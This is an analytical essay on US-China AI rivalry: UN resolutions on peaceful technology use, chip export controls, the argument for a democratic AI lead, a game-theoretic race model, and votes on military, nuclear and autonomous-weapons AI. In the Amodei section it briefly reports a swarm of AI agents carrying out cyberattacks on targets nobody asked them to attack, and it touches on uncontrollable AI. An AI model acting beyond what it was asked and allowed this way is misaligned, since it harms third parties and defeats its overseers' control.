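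The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution borrows from older arms control treaties. It begins by recalling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, all of which ban weapons and promise members access to peaceful technology. Under the nuclear treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they can have reactors. No treaty contains a similar bargain for AI chips. China is asking for access, but AI has no equivalent of the inspections that made such access acceptable to nuclear suppliers.

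The table below shows votes from UN records of *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) and the 2024 resolution with the same title. The last row counts the rest of the UN's 193 members.

| | 24 December 2021 | 2 December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 78 | 105 | +27 |
| Against | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Abstained | 32 | 24 | −8 |
| Did not vote | 30 | 11 | −19 |

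Support for China's resolution grew a lot, but opposition, mainly from the United States and its allies, did not shrink. Most of the net gain came from countries that had not voted in 2021. The General Assembly also adopted a version in December 2022 and a fourth in December 2026. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a Xinhua report by 万 and 曹 (2026), reports that Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said, without giving the number, that the 2026 resolution had passed with a high vote. He condemned the "abuse" of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain".

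Regime type explains only some of the support. The 27 sponsors that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed for the first resolution included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Syria, but also the small democracies of Vanuatu, Kiribati and Dominica. A majority of 105 states must include many governments that have no dispute with the United States and want to buy technology. Russia's sponsorship is odd because Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the groups that restrict such trade.

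China has a reasonable case that the chip controls deny development. BIS called AI "a quintessential dual-use technology" and listed its benefits for schools and hospitals in a rule meant to make exports to trusted data centres easier. Morrison Foerster says the aim since 2022 has been to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for both military and civilian AI. A control that covers civilian AI because it could strengthen a rival's economy does deny development, even if it also has other effects. The new licence rules for Brazil and Indonesia will probably increase support for this complaint.

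The case is much weaker against the 2019 listings. Refusing to supply the police in Xinjiang with face-matching equipment doesn't deprive a poor country of a hospital, but the resolution's language about "restrictions" doesn't distinguish between the two. China also uses export controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the General Assembly adopted the third resolution, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing national security. It was retaliating for chip rules Washington had announced the day before, but Chinese officials evidently accept that a state may withhold dual-use goods from a rival.

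### Leverage, trust and separate tracks

People who want an AI safety agreement with China disagree about how export controls affect its chances. Some think controls give Washington something to bargain with, while others think they destroy the trust a deal needs. A third group thinks governments can restrict trade and discuss safety at the same time without one much affecting the other. People who want controls mainly to preserve an American lead may not care which view is right. The dates provide a rough test of these views.

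| Change in export controls | Nearest step on AI safety |
|---|---|
| October 2023: BIS tightens the chip rules | November 2023: China and the United States sign a joint declaration at Britain's AI summit, and their presidents agree to hold talks on AI |
| December 2024: BIS tightens them again | November 2024: the presidents agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| January 2026: BIS relaxes the rules for the H200 | September 2026: the two governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
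| 19 November 2026: the rules on rented computing take effect | The same day: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree that humans should be involved in military decisions |

Export controls clearly can give leverage. The United States traded the forensic institute's listing for help with fentanyl, and the rule on subsidiaries for rare earths. But China is not known to have accepted any limit on AI in return for chips, and Washington doesn't seem to have tried very hard to get one. When it reopened sales of the H200, it asked for a share of the revenue and a cap on volume, but it could also have asked for published safety tests. Offering chips for safety commitments would have been difficult, because an administration that calls chips vital to national security can't easily promise to keep selling them. Low demand for the H200 suggests the offer would also be worth less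 now.

China did not walk away in November 2023 or November 2026, when new controls were only weeks or days old, which suggests that controls do not destroy trust altogether. The 2024 case is weaker evidence, because the nuclear statement came before the new controls and Chinese leaders may not have known they were coming. China did complain about American restrictions at the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, and the Biden administration never held a second round. This is consistent with controls damaging trust, but the two governments had many other quarrels that year.

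The agreements in the table are all on the lowest two rungs of the ladder. They impose few burdens and need little trust. Loss of trust could still be why no stronger agreements exist, but we can't tell from the dates, because both governments have other reasons to avoid inspections.

Bessent is the clearest advocate of separate tracks. He said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the rivalry over AI would not affect it. The dates mostly support him on statements and channels, but the two tracks are connected within the American government. If Trump is right about Lutnick, officials delayed enforcing the law against a suspected smuggling operation in order to protect relations with Beijing. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries also suggests a connection. Diplomacy has changed the export controls more visibly than the controls have changed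 what the two sides say about safety.

It would be much harder to keep export controls separate from a verified limit on large AI systems, because inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Export controls help with the count, since licences and customer checks create records of who has chips. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they have, rent chips under other names and buy from Huawei, whose sales no American office tracks. A Chinese laboratory that declared its full stock to an inspector might be handing over evidence of smuggling, so negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips already in the country to get an accurate count.

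## The argument that democracies must win the AI race

Besides worrying about particular weapons and police systems, many American supporters of chip controls think the country that leads in advanced AI will be able to dominate the others, so they want that country to be a democracy. Their argument has four steps.

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive military and economic power.
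2. An authoritarian government with that power would use it to make its rule permanent.
3. If democracies hold back, an authoritarian state, most likely China, will take the lead.
4. Democracies should therefore build a large lead first and negotiate afterwards.

The conclusion postpones any serious international agreement until democracies have a secure lead. Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion, for example because they think trying to get ahead is too dangerous.

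### The main texts, and what their writers think now

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its rivals and gain military superiority, then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to lead by a year or two instead of a month or two, so that developers would have time to slow down for safety when it mattered most. The United States could then offer China a deal from a position of strength.

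In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed cutting regulation, building data centres faster, selling American AI abroad and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also supported testing models for national security risks and research into how they work. Unlike Amodei and Aschenbrenner, the administration did not propose that a dominant America should later negotiate safety rules with China.

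Amodei has changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

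Amodei has not changed his mind about who should lead. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He also doubted that such a freeze would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

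Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's plan, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that kept companies in their existing order would benefit the leader. That is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

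The other writers seem to have changed their views less. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan, were still warning in 2026 against global governance and against state laws that might cause America to lose its lead.

### How much power a lead would bring

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why AI might be decisive. He imagines AI systems that amount to a country of 100 million geniuses. Whoever owned them could assign ten million to military strategy, ten million to weapons research, ten million to making drones, and so on. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

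In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, since wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. China is very strong in manufacturing, so it might get more military value from a second-best model than the United States would from the best one.

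A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Abiri (2025) argues in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

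These figures probably exaggerate how much China caught up. Gaps in exam scores have to shrink as both models approach full marks, and users' votes are weak evidence of which model is better at designing a weapon. Abiri's better evidence is the falling cost of AI. Running a model of a given quality cost about $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and $0.07 two years later. A country that can't afford the newest capability can therefore often afford it soon afterwards, although by then the leader will have something better.

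Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains China's progress differently. Chinese companies have talented researchers, but Anthropic says they stay close mainly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and "distilling" American models, which means using a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Anthropic thinks the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping all this. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends. Its explanation partly supports Abiri, because a lead is not very secure if competitors can copy it by collecting a model's answers. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret military program that built the first atomic bomb.

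Abiri's figures end in early 2025, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. If AI is now speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and the claim that AI gives decisive power becomes more plausible. But this also makes racing more dangerous. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against developing superhuman AI, made this his main objection to the entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the strategy harms America's own security because developers are closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it.

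### What an authoritarian winner would do

Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse, take bribes or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. Even the police platform in Xinjiang relies on a huge number of officials. AI that did their work would make repression much cheaper and leave fewer people who could refuse to take part. But that doesn't show that a regime could rule permanently. The studies of Chinese police purchases suggest that facial recognition reduces unrest somewhat, and no government has yet had the kind of AI that Anthropic describes.

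Even permanent dictatorship in China would not necessarily mean Chinese rule elsewhere. "Authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and some repressive governments are cautious abroad. But a government that was cautious because it was weak might not stay cautious if it had overwhelming power. China also claims Taiwan, and Anthropic accuses it of hacking foreign companies and governments. A Chinese victory would probably threaten some countries much more than others.

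Amodei accepts that a democratic winner could also abuse its power, and warns that AI could help someone seize power in a democracy. Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on their fellow citizens, but an automated drone army might not. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. According to The Decoder, the central demand of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The case for a democratic lead therefore depends partly on limiting how democracies themselves use AI, and the Pentagon rejected two such limits when Anthropic put them in a contract.

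People who fear a race often play down authoritarianism, and people who fear authoritarianism often expect AI to be easy to control. *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad*, an online forum post, points out that these beliefs are not logically connected. A race could be extremely dangerous and the rival government could also be as bad as its critics say. The post holds that both are true and that a democratic winner would be preferable if somebody has to win, but it opposes racing for now because cooperation seems worth trying. If nobody can work out how to control AI, it makes no difference who wins the race.

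### What restraint would cost

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that to beat China, America should "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden its developers with European-style rules. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to affect the race, and getting there first makes a country safer despite the risks of going fast.

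Abiri finds similar reasoning in Beijing. In 2018 Xi told party leaders that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy standard that companies could not realistically meet from their draft rules for generative AI, but kept the rules on political content. If each government loosens its safety rules because of the other, neither gains on its rival and both take more risk. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

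Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation by giving companies certainty. This part of the case is weaker because much of the research is on environmental regulation. Those studies generally find small effects on competitiveness, but the effects of requiring filters in factories are a poor guide to the effects of delaying a new AI model.

The risk of losing the race is a much stronger argument against a unilateral pause than against safety rules in general. A few weeks of testing before release would not give China the lead if the United States is several months ahead, and stronger protection against theft might even increase the American lead. But the United States could well lose its lead if it alone paused for a year. Amodei, a prominent supporter of a democratic lead, now supports mandatory outside testing and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, so he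 thinks such rules are compatible with keeping that lead.

### Whether the race was talked into being

Some critics think that American companies helped create the race they describe. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) calls this a case of securitization. AI companies had talked about benefits for all humanity, then began to present a Chinese lead as a threat to the West, which helped them win government support and avoid unwanted regulation. But if American executives say that the loser will face permanent subjugation, the natural response for Chinese leaders is to race harder or try to stop the American effort. Werner worries that China might even attack Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

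The timing doesn't fit the strongest version of this claim. Xi's "high ground" speech came four years before ChatGPT, and China was subsidising its chip industry well before the American controls of 2022. Werner cites China's $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024 as part of the reaction, but it was the third such fund in a decade. However, the companies may have encouraged a race to build superintelligence, which is different from wanting to be strong in AI. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins is common among American policymakers and think tanks.

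China's reaction to Amodei's September essay supports Werner on one point. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The essay was a personal one, and the US government had labelled Amodei's company a security risk, but Chinese officials still treated the essay as American policy, either sincerely or because it was useful. An executive who exaggerates the race to persuade Congress may therefore also help Chinese officials who want to spend more on it.

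### Leading first and negotiating later

Anthropic thinks talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A strong country can offer more and threaten more. In a close race, companies on both sides have reason to skip tests, and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei proposes a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and gradually admit any country willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

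The closest historical precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed the technology under international control. One explanation for its failure, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. This suggests rivals may negotiate more seriously when they are roughly equal.

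However, Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A large lead could make the leader more careful while also making the follower less willing to sign. The Baruch Plan is also a single case, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory.

A country that is behind also has little reason to cooperate with a plan to negotiate later, when it will be weaker. It would do better to bargain now, steal what it can or race harder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need for China's cooperation while calling for measures to slow China down. Cooperating would require trusting the leader to keep promises that nobody could enforce. Amodei's offer to share benefits is meant to help with this, but a country with overwhelming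 power could withdraw it.

The effort to get ahead can also look like preparation for an attack. In what scholars call the security dilemma, one state arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this dilemma. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed coalition would also lack legitimacy and ways to verify what outsiders do. Chip controls, the part of the strategy already in place, are not yet known to have led China to limit AI.

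But waiting for equality is also unattractive if the other side would misuse its power. One compromise is to prepare for an agreement while competing, so that neither side has to give up its position before it knows whether a deal is possible. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to work on guidelines and verification now.

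### A mathematical model of the race

Many of these disagreements are ultimately about how bad it would be if the other side won. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

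A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If *e* is 1, it considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI is safe with probability *s* and the team prefers its own safe win by *e*. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

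*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

When this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams can see each other's capability. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, which could show how careful a team is as well as how capable.

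When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.3 when enmity is 1, but complete safety when enmity is 0.3. This supports Anthropic's view that a large lead is valuable. But a government that builds its lead in ways that make its rival more hostile may gain little or no safety, because greater enmity requires a larger lead for the same safety.

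### A worked example with invented numbers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can choose any level of safety. The effect of enmity on agreement is easier to see with just two states, each choosing between care and speed. The numbers here are invented.

The states are equally capable, so each wins half the time if they make the same choice. A fast state beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one 30% of the time. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* and a disaster is worth 0.

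If both states are careful, the expected value for each is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *e*), or 1 − 0.5*e*. If one state goes fast while its rival is careful, it wins safely 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and its rival wins safely 20% of the time. Its expected value is then 0.56 + 0.2 × (1 − *e*), or 0.76 − 0.2*e*. The other two results are calculated the same way.

| A state's expected value | Rival chooses care | Rival chooses speed |
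|---|---|---|
| It chooses care | 1 − 0.5*e* | 0.76 − 0.56*e* |
| It chooses speed | 0.76 − 0.2*e* | 0.7 − 0.35*e* |

Against a careful rival, care is better when *e* is below 0.8, because 1 − 0.5*e* is then greater than 0.76 − 0.2*e*. Against a fast rival, care is better when *e* is below about 0.29, because 0.76 − 0.56*e* is then greater than 0.7 − 0.35*e*. As enmity rises, the game therefore changes at about 0.29 and again at 0.8.

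| Enmity | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.29 | Care, whatever the rival does | No conflict |
| From about 0.29 to 0.8 | Whatever the rival chooses | Assurance game |
| Above 0.8 | Speed, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the assurance game, the trust a state needs to choose care rises quickly with enmity. At *e* = 0.5, care is the better choice if the state sees at least a one in three chance that its rival will be careful. At *e* = 0.7, the chance has to be about three in four. Talks and joint statements could make a real difference, but they have to be much more convincing when enmity is higher.

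Above 0.8 they no longer help. At *e* = 0.9, two careful states would expect 0.55 each, but either could get 0.58 by being the only one to go fast. So both go fast, and each ends up with about 0.39. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%, although the technology is the same as at lower enmity. Fear of living under a rival's rule can by itself make an agreement that relies on trust unworkable, even between governments that agree completely about the dangers of AI.

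Belief in those dangers has the opposite effect, because the greater the perceived risk, the more enmity it takes to create a prisoner's dilemma. If a fast winner caused disaster only 10% of the time, the dilemma would begin at an enmity of about 0.27. If it caused disaster more than 37.5% of the time, no enmity up to 1 would create one, because going fast would be too risky even for a state that hated its rival. Evidence that convinced both governments of the risk could therefore do as much for agreement as better relations between them.

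The example assumes that the states are equal, and the United States and China are not. A state with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead, while one that is far behind may see speed as its only chance. The two countries may also differ in enmity. If one has an *e* of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the first will go fast whatever the other does, and the second will then go fast too.

Real governments also make many decisions over many years. If a state can respond later to a broken promise, its rival has a reason to keep its promises. That reason is weaker if one side expects to win so decisively that the other won't be able to respond, so the whole argument depends heavily on the claim about decisive power.

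Verification changes the result even more. If each state could see at once that the other had gone fast, and could match it before falling behind, neither could gain by going fast alone. They would then be choosing between both being careful and both going fast, and both being careful is better at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. Even two governments that detest each other could make a deal, though inspectors would have to detect a secret project early enough for the other side to catch up.

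The example also treats enmity as a given, but some of the fear behind it may be justified. If a rival's victory would bring permanent repression, a high *e* is accurate, and a government that convinced itself that *e* was lower would be taking a serious risk. It would be safer to change what happens after a rival wins, for example through shared control of the most powerful systems or guarantees that the winner can't easily withdraw. Both governments would need such guarantees, because Chinese leaders also have reasons to fear an America with overwhelming power.

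## Votes and declarations on military and nuclear AI

Anyone modelling an AI race has to assume how much each government values restraint. Votes on military AI provide some evidence, because governments take public positions on the same text, often on the same day, and some of them explain why. Since 2023 they have considered three summit declarations and a series of UN resolutions, and have negotiated over autonomous weapons. Most governments voted for the UN resolutions, but far fewer endorsed the summit declarations. The United States moved from support to opposition, and China has supported some texts but not others.

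### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
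| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The earlier totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present initially signed the declaration, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Ten more have since joined, according to the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

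Most of the 45 signatories are democracies, but Morocco, Pakistan, Singapore and Turkey also signed. The signatories include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not sign, although later that year all three proposed negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a government opposes limits.

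The states that signed the A Coruña text accepted 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to share.

An expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, had made five main recommendations in September 2025. The signatories adopted two, which were to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to have national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three:

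- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent forum for dialogue
- a network of experts to help countries build knowledge and skills

The Seoul text included a non-binding sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the 2026 text was weaker on this subject.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. The dilemma applies to some of the principles more than others. Testing makes an army's targeting software more reliable, so the army has a reason to do it even if its rivals don't. But requiring a person to approve each strike causes a delay that could let a faster enemy shoot first.

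Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

China's delegation said at the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. It also said China would "advance military intelligentization", according to the official statement in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In a *Beijing Daily* piece summarised in the same article, Jin Liang attributes China's refusal to join the declaration partly to the vagueness of "responsible use" and partly to China's need for room to catch up. Jin thinks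 the United States refused in order to protect its lead.

If Jin is right, the leader and the follower both stayed out to improve their relative position. But Jin's article isn't an official explanation. The complaint about vague wording is not very convincing, because China had endorsed a text on "responsible" military AI in 2023, when the phrase was no clearer.

### Why the United States changed its vote

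The Netherlands and South Korea also took their ideas to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on this subject are not binding. Every member can vote on a draft twice, first in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and a few weeks later in the Assembly itself.

In 2024, the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, 79/239, by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour.

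On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is in neither group, so it presumably voted in favour, two months before it declined to sign at A Coruña.

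The American switch is useful evidence because little else had changed in a year except the president. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, but the United States had the same political system and roughly the same military interests. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the main new element was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). UN officials estimated that the meeting would add about $78,000 in costs. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The Americans were presumably more worried about what might follow the meeting than about the meeting itself.

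The committee also voted on individual paragraphs, and the results fit this explanation. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the UN, lists them in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Four states voted against a paragraph on the format of the Geneva meeting. One voted against a paragraph on international law, and 12 abstained. None voted against a paragraph that Russia had criticised for promoting the REAIM summits. The opponents seemed to object more to starting a UN process than to most of the principles.

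Russia's objections were broader. Its delegate said the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" and exaggerating the risks, since AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors. Russia also thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Belarus complained that the resolution did not define its key concepts. Iran said it was too early to claim that existing international law fully applied to AI, and that a few countries must not monopolise the technology.

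The sponsors had tried to avoid this resistance. The Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach with no "fixed endpoint", which may have helped keep the support of 167 states but did not satisfy the United States or Russia. The Geneva exchange was scheduled for June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described that summer's UN discussions as a new forum on norms for military AI.

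### The nuclear powers and resolution 80/23

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a Mexican proposal on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as resolution 80/23. NC3 covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide how to respond and carry their orders to the forces. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

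All nine nuclear-armed states therefore withheld their support. Of the other 162 states that voted, 118 (73%) were in favour.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not on its own initiate a decision to use these weapons, and to tell relevant forums how they are carrying out those policies. States can leave out anything that would harm national security.

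Software in a warning system could mistake a satellite signal for a missile launch. A president would still decide how to respond, but would have only a few minutes and would be acting on a false alarm. RSIS notes that such software has little real data to learn from and that an enemy could tamper with its training data. People under pressure may also place too much trust in a machine that reports high confidence.

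Russia opposed the resolution, saying that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining, but none of the opponents argued that machines should launch nuclear weapons. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the nuclear risks from AI and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage their forces and what they disclose about them.

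The complaint about benefits has some basis. The Assembly mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could help an officer spot a false alarm. But this seems a small reason to reject the whole resolution, and the sponsors could have fixed the omission with one sentence.

The wording on human control may have mattered more. The resolution cites earlier promises by four of these governments. China and the United States had promised human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the president in the example would still have that control. France and Britain had promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which should cover an important warning. The Assembly's demand covers the whole of the command systems. A strict reader could apply it to software that filters radar noise or chooses a route for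 a message, and a government might reasonably want to know the demand's limits.

A nuclear-armed state could also dislike the rest of the resolution, which begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. These governments regularly oppose UN texts on disarmament. The Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons passed the same day by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution received almost the same number of votes in favour, but far fewer against and far more abstentions. Many allies of nuclear powers probably voted against the treaty resolution but abstained on the AI one, so the focus on AI may have softened the usual division over nuclear weapons without removing it.

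### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. A new protocol would be a binding rule, which is one rung below a verified rule on the ladder of agreement.

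The General Assembly has repeatedly voted by large majorities to encourage these talks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) records a vote of 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, in December 2024. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against. China abstained, as did Turkey, a major drone exporter, and Poland, the only EU member to do so. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

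But the convention works by consensus, so one member can block what all the others want. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the convention's expert group agreed on a text about possible rules in September 2026, and that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The members then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

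Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an Irish-led group of 50 states, including Brazil, Mexico, France, Germany and Italy, that wanted a strict mandate. Under it, experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. Britain did not join the group. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a non-binding instrument and that a Russian spokeswoman called restrictions or bans "premature".

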